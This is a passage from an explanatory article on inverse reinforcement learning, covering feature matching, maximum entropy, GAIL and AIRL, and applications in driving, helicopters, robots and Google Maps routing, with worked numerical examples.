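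A recording of a real driver also covers only some of the states. For this case, Ng and Russell replaced the list of rewards with a weighted sum of features and compared the demonstrator with a growing set of other policies. According to The Gradient, the algorithm finds the weights that give the demonstrator the largest advantage over the policies in the set, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but aimed for a policy as good as the demonstrator's, whether or not the weights were right.

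### Matching totals without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator's reward for a state *s* is

*R*(*s*) = *w*·φ(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*s*)

where φ is a list of *k* known features, each between 0 and 1, and *w* is a list of unknown weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Scaling all the weights down to meet this limit does not change which policy is best.

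A policy's *feature expectations*, written μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = average of (φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + …) when following policy π

The average return of the policy is then *w*·μ(π). In the lorry example from the start, without discounting, the overtaking car's totals over five steps were 5 for progress, 1 for short gaps and 2 for lane changes. With weights of 2, −1 and −1, its return was 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. Another drive with the same three totals would have the same return as this one whatever the weights were, so a car that matches the driver's totals also matches the driver's return, even if nobody knows the weights.

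The match does not have to be exact. Let μE be the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that a new policy's are within a distance ε of them. (Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, with one dimension for each feature.) For any allowed weights,

|*w*·μ(π) − *w*·μE| ≤ ‖*w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of two arrows to the product of their lengths. The second holds because weights whose sizes add up to at most 1 form an arrow no longer than 1. The new policy's return is therefore within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the demonstrator's weights are.

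### Guessing weights and solving again

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, *t*.
3. If *t* is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature expectations and return to step 2.

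When the loop stops, no allowed weights give the demonstrator an advantage of more than ε over every policy in the set. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as the demonstrator under the true weights, but the algorithm cannot determine which. A person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the machine can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to μE. A mixture of at most *k* + 1 policies is always enough.

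Step 2 requires software for quadratic programming. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version, the projection method, which needs only arithmetic. It draws a line from the current mixture to the newest policy. The point on that line closest to μE becomes the new mixture, and the vector from that point to μE gives the next weights.

Suppose the features are driving at full speed and following too closely, and each number in μ is a share of driving time. The demonstrator drives at full speed 80% of the time and follows too closely 10% of the time, so μE = (0.8, 0.1). The starting policy has μ₀ = (0.2, 0.5), which is a distance of 0.72 from μE. The first weights are the difference μE − μ₀ = (0.6, −0.4), which reward driving at full speed and penalise following too closely.

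Suppose the best policy for these weights has μ₁ = (1.0, 0.3). The point closest to μE on the line between μ₀ and μ₁ is about (0.86, 0.34), which the car can achieve by using the new policy on 82% of drives and the old one on the rest. The distance to μE has fallen to 0.24. The next weights are (0.8 − 0.86, 0.1 − 0.34), or about (−0.06, −0.24).

| Round | Weights on speed and short gaps | Best policy for these weights | Mixture after the round | Distance from demonstrator |
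|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | (0.20, 0.50) | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.6, −0.4 | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.86, 0.34) | 0.24 |
| 2 | −0.06, −0.24 | (0, 0) | (0.73, 0.28) | 0.20 |

The weight on speed is now negative, even though the demonstrator drives at full speed most of the time. The mixture is slightly faster than the demonstrator, and the next policy has to correct that. The weights guide the search and need not match what the demonstrator values. If the car is allowed to park, parking is the best policy for the second set of weights, because it avoids both speed and short gaps. After this round, the weight on speed becomes positive again, at about 0.07.

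The mixture would now leave the car parked on 15% of drives, go at full speed throughout on 70%, and use the poor starting policy on the remaining 15%. Further rounds would bring its averages closer to the demonstrator's, but individual drives could still differ from the demonstrator's. A mixture with matching averages would count as equally good as the demonstrator because the guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features.

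### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about the algorithm. The first limits the number of rounds. Both versions stop with *t* ≤ ε after at most

*n* = O( *k* / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( *k* / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O means "up to a constant factor". In the proof, every round that starts more than ε away from μE shrinks the distance by at least a fixed proportion. Since the starting distance also has a limit, the loop cannot go on for ever.

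The second theorem covers the number of demonstrations. In practice, a researcher has to estimate μE by averaging over *m* recorded runs, and the average may be off by chance. To bring the policy's return within ε of the demonstrator's with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2*k*/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of *m* samples is likely to be from the true average. It applies the inequality to each feature and adds up the chances of a bad estimate.

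The number of states appears in neither formula. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many features the reward has, so a short list is very useful. The limits are still very loose. With 15 features, a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the second theorem gives a limit of about 19,000 demonstrations. At the same tolerance, the proof of the first gives a limit of about 11,000 rounds. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng used 15 features, one demonstration and 30 rounds.

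The theorems assume that the features can express the demonstrator's reward. A driver who leaves extra room for cyclists, for example, might have a reward that no combination of speed, gaps and lanes can express. If the features miss part of the reward, the policy may do worse than the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the largest error in the expressed reward at any state.

### Tests on a grid and a highway

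Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each attempted move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the program in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions and gave rewards to a few at random. The algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than the three methods that copied actions needed. One of these repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, which was too crude to ever reach the expert's level.

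The comparison favoured the inferred reward because the 64 features matched the regions that determined the true reward, and because the algorithm had an exact model of how moves worked, which the copying methods did not use. The result shows how much a learner can gain from good features and a good model, but an engineer with a real car may have neither.

For the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulated highway on which the car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than other traffic. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded which of these positions the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each demonstration, and the researchers then picked a policy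 by inspection.

| Style | Demonstrator's time in collision | Learned policy's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
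| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng reported that the algorithm reproduced every style, judging by how the driving looked. They had no true reward to score it against. The share of time spent in each lane was also close in most cases. The "nice" demonstrator and the policy learned from it both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The match was less close for the "nasty" style, where the policy spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator spent 47%.

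The researchers observed that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but their theory did not guarantee this, and some of the weights for the middle-lane style did not. The driver ignored other cars, yet the learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, so hitting a car increases the reward. The driver also never used the left or right lane, so the two minutes of driving contained no evidence of a preference between them, yet the weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The weights for driving off the road were only −0.01 on the left and −0.02 on the right. If roadworks closed the middle lane, leaving the road would therefore be penalised less than using either open lane.

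### Mimicry

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that Abbeel and Ng's method directly imitates the demonstrator, even though it uses reinforcement learning. On this reading, the learned reward is a classifier that tells the demonstrator apart from the policies found so far. Each round of reinforcement learning searches for a policy that the classifier will label as the demonstrator's, and each new set of weights exposes the remaining differences. Abbeel and Ng themselves pointed out that finding the weights is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to separate the demonstrator from the learned policies.

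A feature can therefore receive a large weight because it distinguishes the demonstrator from the program, even if it matters little to the demonstrator. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the program cannot learn to. Collecting the star then reliably identifies a human player. A program rewarded for stars may spend its time failing to get them and score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that reinforcement learning can find the best policy for any weights.

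Christiano suggests that the human should look at what the classifier has learned and change the demonstration. In the game, the human would stop collecting stars but keep trying to score, so the classifier would have to find another difference. With a weighted sum of features, the human may be able to see the problem by reading the weights. In a more complicated game, a person may find it hard to move the way a program does and might need software to help produce the demonstration.

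Christiano also writes that the method will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly, because its return then equals the demonstrator's under any weights. It is not quite true of the method as Abbeel and Ng used it, since they picked single policies by inspection. Their "nasty" car, which was meant to hit other cars, spent more time hitting them than the demonstrator did.

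Mimicry may be enough for a designer who wants a car to drive like a particular person on similar roads. But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies only in the setting where the algorithm trained the policy, so it does not show that the learned reward transfers to new situations. The weights may be useless elsewhere, as the parked car in the projection example shows. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise distinguish a reward good enough for imitation from the specific reward needed to predict behaviour in a changed environment.

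### Route planners, car parks and helicopters

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) applied these ideas to route planning for outdoor robots in *Maximum Margin Planning*. They noted that a designer often knows which route a robot should take but finds it much harder to specify costs that make the planner choose it. Their method learns to turn terrain features into costs so that the planner's lowest-cost route resembles the one a human teacher drew. It works with fast existing planners, such as A* search, and produces a single cost function, so it doesn't need a mixture of policies.

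The teacher's route must cost less than every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. If the difference is measured as the number of map squares on the alternative that the teacher's route does not cross, a route with two such squares must cost at least 2 more than the teacher's, and a route with 20 must cost at least 20 more. When the planner returns a route that breaks this rule, the algorithm raises the cost of features more common on that route and lowers the cost of features more common on the teacher's.

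People still had to supply the terrain features and the measure of difference. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) automated part of this work in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. Their method trains simple classifiers or regression models to build new features when the existing ones cannot make the teacher's route score well enough. They applied it to outdoor navigation and legged robots.

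In 2008, Abbeel, Dmitri Dolgov, Ng and Sebastian Thrun used demonstrations to tune the planner of a robotic car in a car park. The planner's cost function had several terms, whose weights engineers would normally have set by hand. The algorithm inferred the weights from a few demonstrated drives, but engineers still chose the terms.

A helicopter's movements are hard to model, and it is also hard to write a reward function for them. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter and used the flights to help find both a model and a reward function. An optimal-control algorithm then computed how to fly. The helicopter was the first to complete four aerobatic manoeuvres autonomously: a forward flip, a sideways roll, and two "funnels", in which it flies sideways in a circle with its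 nose or its tail pointing to the centre. The researchers still had to choose the manoeuvres and the form of the reward.

Later helicopter work relied more on learning a path for the helicopter to follow. Once a machine has a target path, its reward can penalise the squared distance from that path, as Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal had done with a robot arm in 1997. Abbeel and Ng had rejected this approach for highway driving because the traffic is different every time, but a helicopter performing stunts in an empty sky can follow much the same path on each flight. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) taught their helicopters a manoeuvre called "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest in aerobatics, although the expert had demonstrated only flips on the spot.

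## Inferring a reward from imperfect choices, and with neural networks

People do not always make the same choice in the same situation. A driver who meets the same slow lorry on ten mornings might overtake it seven times and stay behind it three times. In the earlier lorry example, a driver who always picks the better drive would sometimes overtake and sometimes stay behind only if the penalty for a lane change were exactly 1.5, which makes the two drives equally good. That driver would then have no reason to overtake more often than stay behind.

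*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes the problems that imperfect choices cause for earlier methods. Maximum margin planning needs a reward under which the demonstrated route scores clearly higher than every alternative. Often no such reward exists, because the driver is inconsistent or the map leaves out something the driver cares about. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can handle inconsistency by mixing policies, but many mixtures have the same average features. Suppose three routes to a station have zero, one and two turns across oncoming traffic. A driver who averages one such turn per trip might always take the middle route or might alternate between the other two, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

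### Probabilities for whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues gave every route a probability. Many sets of probabilities match the demonstrator's average features, so they chose the set with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This choice adds no preference between routes beyond what matching those averages requires. For the driver who averages one turn, it gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

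Let *f*ᵢ be the feature totals on route *i*, *p*ᵢ its probability and *f*ᴱ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to

maximise −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, subject to Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ = *f*ᴱ and Σ *p*ᵢ = 1

The standard method, due to Lagrange, attaches a multiplier to each constraint. With multipliers θ for the features and *c* for the total probability, the slope with respect to each *p*ᵢ has to be zero:

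−log *p*ᵢ − 1 + θ·*f*ᵢ + *c* = 0

Solving for *p*ᵢ gives

*p*ᵢ = exp(θ·*f*ᵢ) / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ exp(θ·*f*ⱼ) over all routes *j*

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·*f*ᵢ is the return of route *i*. The probability of a route is therefore proportional to exp(return). Routes with equal returns are equally likely, and a route whose return is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Physicists call this distribution a Boltzmann distribution. Economists use similar models of choice, and *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) proves that the maximum-entropy method is a special case of one of them.

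The model can explain the driver who overtakes on seven mornings out of ten. Odds of seven to three mean that the return from overtaking is log(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than the return from staying behind. With the other two weights fixed at 2 and −1, the penalty for a lane change is about 1.08, if drivers err in the way the formula assumes. The size of the weights now matters too, because doubling all of them leaves the best route unchanged but describes a driver who takes it more often.

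To fit the weights, the algorithm maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated routes, which is θ·*f*ᴱ − log *Z*. The slope of log *Z* is the model's own average of the features, so

gradient = *f*ᴱ − Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

This is the demonstrator's average features minus the model's. When the difference is zero, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the return applies again.

Suppose the weight on turns across traffic starts at −1, and that in ten trips to the station a driver took the first of the three routes five times, the second three times and the third twice.

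| Turns across traffic | Return | exp(return) | Probability | After one step | Driver's share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

The driver averages 0.7 turns per trip and the model averages 0.42, so the gradient is 0.28. Adding the gradient to the weight raises the weight to −0.72 and the model's average to 0.55. After further steps, the weight settles at −0.47, where the model's average matches the driver's 0.7 and the probabilities are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.19.

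A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up exp(return) over all the routes from each junction to the destination. Comparing these sums gives the probability of each turn. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to calculate how often the model's routes include each road. The calculation is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. For uncertain outcomes, the 2008 method used an approximation, which Ziebart later replaced with maximum causal entropy.

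### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours of driving during a 12-week period. The researchers divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

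Their road map had more than 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 features, which were the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the numbers of left, right, hard left, hard right and straight-on transitions. To save time, they summed only over a limited class of reasonably good routes. They then gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

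| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Noisy choice between whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The junction model applies the exponential formula to one turn at a time, which distorts the probabilities of whole routes. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin on the same road. The junction model splits the probability evenly between the two possible first roads, so the route with its own first road gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The whole-route model gives each route a third. On a geometric average, it gave the recorded routes probabilities about 2.9 times as high as the junction model did.

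The gain in accuracy over predicting the fastest route was modest, at 6.4 percentage points of distance. The best model still got more than a tenth of the route wrong on nearly half of the trips. Its features did not include the time of day or the weather. The study tested only predictions of where people would drive, so it doesn't show that a car could drive well using the inferred reward.

Ziebart and colleagues also used the probabilities of whole routes to predict destinations. For each candidate destination, they added up exp(return) over all routes to it from the car's current position, divided by the same sum from the car's starting point, and multiplied by how often drivers go there. A taxi heading west has made poor progress towards a destination in the east, so the ratio for that destination is small.

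### Probabilities for rewards

Maximum-entropy fitting returns one set of weights but doesn't show how certain they are. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) gave each possible reward function a probability and updated it with every demonstrated action. They took the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(α*Q*), where *Q* is the best return available after that action and α measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. Suppose the penalty for a lane change is either 1 or 2, both equally likely at first, α is 1, and the driver can only overtake the lorry or stay behind it. The driver would overtake 73% of the time at the lower penalty and 27% at the higher one. Seeing the driver overtake once raises the probability of the lower penalty from 50% to 73%, and seeing this twice raises it to 88%. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best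 policy under this uncertainty is the optimal policy for the average reward. Their algorithm estimates that average by sampling reward functions, which takes a lot of computation because it has to keep checking and updating the best policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a faster way to sample. Choi and Kim (2011) showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most older methods amount to picking the single most probable reward in this framework.

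### Estimating the sum by sampling

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and passed the maximum-entropy gradient back through the network. Training raises the reward in states that the demonstrator visits more often than the model does, and lowers it where the model visits more often. But the method had to solve the whole planning problem after each update, and the paper's experiments covered only small, artificial problems.

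A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so nobody can compute *Z* for it exactly. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates it from samples. If *q* is the probability of drawing a particular movement, the average of exp(return)/*q* over many draws approaches *Z*. In the example with three routes, drawing them evenly gives values of 3.00, 1.10 and 0.41, which average 1.50, the correct value of *Z*. Drawing each route with the probability the model assigns it gives 1.50 every time, so a single draw would be enough.

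Nobody knows the model's probabilities in advance, so Finn and colleagues' algorithm approaches them by alternating between two tasks. It trains a policy on the current cost function, which makes low-cost movements more common among the samples, and then uses the samples to improve the cost function. Reinforcement learning therefore runs in small steps between cost updates and doesn't have to finish before each update.

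They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People guided its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task, and the robot then practised. The algorithm produced a cost function and a policy. In one task, the robot had to place a dish gently in a rack. An earlier attempt to write the cost by hand had made the arm move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds into a cup that it had to locate from camera images.

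| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy trained along with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The right-hand column matters most for the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The learned cost for the dish task could train new policies for other positions in the rack, but the one for pouring worked only about a third of the time. Finn and colleagues explained that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost function.

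Many different cost functions can fit a few dozen demonstrations, so Finn and colleagues also constrained what the network could learn. They penalised abrupt changes in cost along a movement and added a rule that the cost should fall steadily as a demonstration nears its goal. This second constraint suits a task like placing a dish, but not one with no end point. Their attempts to learn a cost directly from camera pixels failed because the demonstrations didn't constrain the cost enough.

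### Replacing the reward with a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016) argued in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that learning a cost function first may be unnecessary if the goal is a policy. They proved that inferring an unrestricted cost function and then training a policy on it produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, with later steps counted less. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every pair of state and action. A program can therefore train a policy to match these frequencies directly, without first completing a cost function.

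An exact match would be a mistake, because a policy could then never enter a situation missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a classifier as a softer measure of the difference. The classifier, or *discriminator*, is a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability *D* that the pair came from the demonstrator. GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record what it does.
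2. Train the discriminator to separate these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − *D*) as the reward.

Suppose the demonstrator pulls out behind slow lorries three times as often as the policy does. An ideal discriminator gives that pair a *D* of 0.75, and the reward is 1.39. If the demonstrator does something only a third as often as the policy, *D* is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, *D* is 0.5 everywhere, so every action gets a reward of 0.69, even driving into the lorry. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) pointed out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Successful training therefore produces a policy but no reward function that could be used to train another one.

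GAIL worked well as a way of copying behaviour. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from programs trained on the true reward. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple reaching task. Feature matching with weighted sums did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant", which suggests that its hand-picked features limited it.

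GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward. A car would have to do that practice in a simulator.

Training can also become unstable because the reward −log(1 − *D*) has no upper limit. It rises from 4.6 when *D* is 0.99 to 6.9 when *D* is 0.999, so a slightly overconfident discriminator can change the policy a lot. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a later fix that caps the reward. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which the discriminator classifies every early attempt correctly and gives the policy almost no signal about how to improve.

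GAIL also has trouble when demonstrators behave differently from one another. If some drivers pass a slow vehicle on the left and others on the right, it may learn a blend that no driver would choose. InfoGAIL, a later version, gives the policy an extra input that selects one style.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of these methods for traffic. When researchers first applied GAIL to recorded highway driving, it reproduced lane keeping and car following more realistically than cloning did, particularly over longer runs. Training is harder when several cars learn at once, because each car's behaviour depends on its neighbours, which makes the discriminator's feedback noisy.

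### Separating the reward from the hints

Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), calculates *D* as

*D* = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π)

where π is the policy's known probability of taking the action and *f* is the output of a neural network. When training succeeds, *D* is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this means that exp(*f*) equals π. If the demonstrator overtakes 70% of the time, *f* is log 0.7 = −0.36 for overtaking and log 0.3 = −1.20 for staying behind. The difference is 0.85, the same difference in return that the noisy-choice model gave for the driver with the lorry.

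This *f* still only records which actions the demonstrator prefers on the roads where training took place. If the roads change, it may reward the old action even when that action no longer leads anywhere useful. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into

*f* = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

where *s* is the current state and *s*′ the next. The terms with *h* have the form of the shaping reward that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, in which *h* plays the part of the potential. They can absorb the hints about how to reach the goal, leaving *g* to describe the goal itself. Fu and colleagues proved that *g* recovers the true reward, apart from an added constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have certain outcomes and the states are sufficiently connected.

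In one test, a program learned to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. Policies trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while policies trained on rewards that also depended on the action kept taking the blocked path.

In a harder test, the researchers inferred a reward from an ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the inferred reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

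| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Policy copied by GAIL from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

This is direct evidence that an inferred reward can be useful where a copied policy fails. However, the policy trained on the inferred reward scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward. The demonstrations came from a program trained on a known reward, so the experiment did not test AIRL on demonstrations from inconsistent people. Leaving actions out of the reward can also lower performance on the original task. On another simulated animal, the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that could also reward actions. When the task did not change, the unrestricted version of AIRL did about as well as GAIL.

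### What researchers use now

The noisy-choice model has lasted better than the algorithms built around it. Gammelli and colleagues still teach maximum entropy as a way to handle reward ambiguity, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that many current methods are based on it. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how the reward depends on the state but keeps the maximum-entropy loss. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the 2008 gradient unchanged.

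For driving, researchers can avoid the hardest part of the calculation by generating a limited number of possible paths. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces *Z* with a sum over these paths, much as the taxi study considered only reasonably good routes. The weights then depend partly on which paths are generated.

Other papers replace or modify adversarial methods for recovering a reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) argues that these methods are too unstable and sensitive to settings to recover a reward reliably, and limits how far the reward can move in each update. *SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward from demonstrations alone, without a discriminator. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps the discriminator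 but uses a language model to search for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward.

The discriminator itself is still common in work on humanoid robots, in a technique called adversarial motion priors. The discriminator compares short stretches of the robot's movement with recorded motion, usually from people, and doesn't require a record of the actions that produced that motion. Its output becomes a "style" reward, which engineers add to a written reward for the task. *DAMP* (2026) trains humanoid walking with a weighted sum of the two rewards. *PhysHSI* (2025), which teaches a real humanoid to interact with objects, adds a third term that penalizes excessive joint forces and speeds.

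In *SkillX* (2026), a humanoid learns several football skills. One discriminator for all of them gave ambiguous guidance, so each skill has its own. The style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (*d* − 1)²)

where *d* is the discriminator's score. The reward is 1 when *d* is 1 and 0 when *d* is −1. It can never exceed 1, so it cannot grow without limit as GAIL's could.

Such a discriminator helps a robot walk or kick like a person but does not specify where it should go or what it should kick. People still have to write that part of the reward. In *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which applies the technique to handling objects, people also set the balance between style and task by hand before training.

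## Learned rewards on real vehicles and robots

### Routes in Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues inferred the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from about 13,000 trips. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues learned a reward function from 110 million trips by people navigating with the app, on a network of 200 million road segments. They believed theirs was the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting, and Google has used the result in Google Maps.

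They compared the inferred reward with a written one, which combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for U-turns, unpaved roads and similar nuisances. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route.

| Routing reward | Cars, worldwide | Cars, nine test cities | Mopeds and scooters, nine test cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
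| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The relative gain over the hand-tuned penalties was about 16% for cars worldwide and 24% for mopeds and scooters. Some of it came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the resulting penalty. In the nine cities, learning weights for general road features raised the figure for cars from 42.7% to 45.5%, while a model with a separate adjustment for every road segment, which allows such corrections, reached 49.3%. Unlike a general preference for paved roads, these adjustments don't carry over to roads that nobody has driven yet.

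In routing, there is also a practical reason to infer a reward instead of copying turns. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of turns for 200 million segments and as many destinations would need 40,000 trillion entries. A segment's reward does not depend on the destination, so Google can calculate it once, store it, and run an ordinary fast search for each request.

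The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the reward model. Barnes and colleagues' method assumes that drivers choose noisily over the next ten segments and take the best route after that. It matched 50.3% of car routes in the nine cities and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method, which matched 50.1%.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users want, because the recorded trips include poor choices. The drivers were also using navigation, so some of them were probably following the app's suggestion. A higher match rate shows that the reward predicts people's routes better, but the study did not measure whether people preferred the new routes.

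### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) described DriveIRL, a planner from the robotaxi developer Motional, in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They called it the first learning-based planner to use inverse reinforcement learning to drive a car in dense city traffic. It generates possible paths, removes the unsafe ones and scores the rest.

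Hand-written code generates the paths. It combines a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², with a few curves that bring the car back to the middle of its lane. This usually gives 50 to 150 candidate paths.

The safety filter is also written by hand. For each candidate, it assumes that the car follows the path for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s², while the vehicles around it brake at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres. Suppose the car and the lorry from the earlier example are both moving at 15 m/s. The car would need about 65 metres to stop and the lorry 32, so the filter would accept a constant speed only if the gap was at least 35 metres.

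A small neural network with about 88,700 adjustable numbers scores the remaining paths. Its inputs are features that people chose:

- the time until the car would hit another road user;
- the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead;
- the largest jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes;
- the largest sideways acceleration;
- how smoothly the path continues the last second of driving;
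- how closely it keeps to the speed limit.

The network turns each feature into a score, taking the others into account, and adds the scores up with learned weights. Training treats the total as a reward in the maximum-entropy formula, with the sum taken over the candidates only. The human's exact path is rarely on the list, so the safe candidate closest to it stands in as the demonstration. Training raises *P*, the probability of that candidate, using the loss

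loss = −(1 − *P*)² × log *P*

The squared factor concentrates training on hard cases. A scene where the network gives the right path a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 1.87, about 1,800 times the loss for a scene where the probability is 0.9. Without the factor, the ratio would be only about 22.

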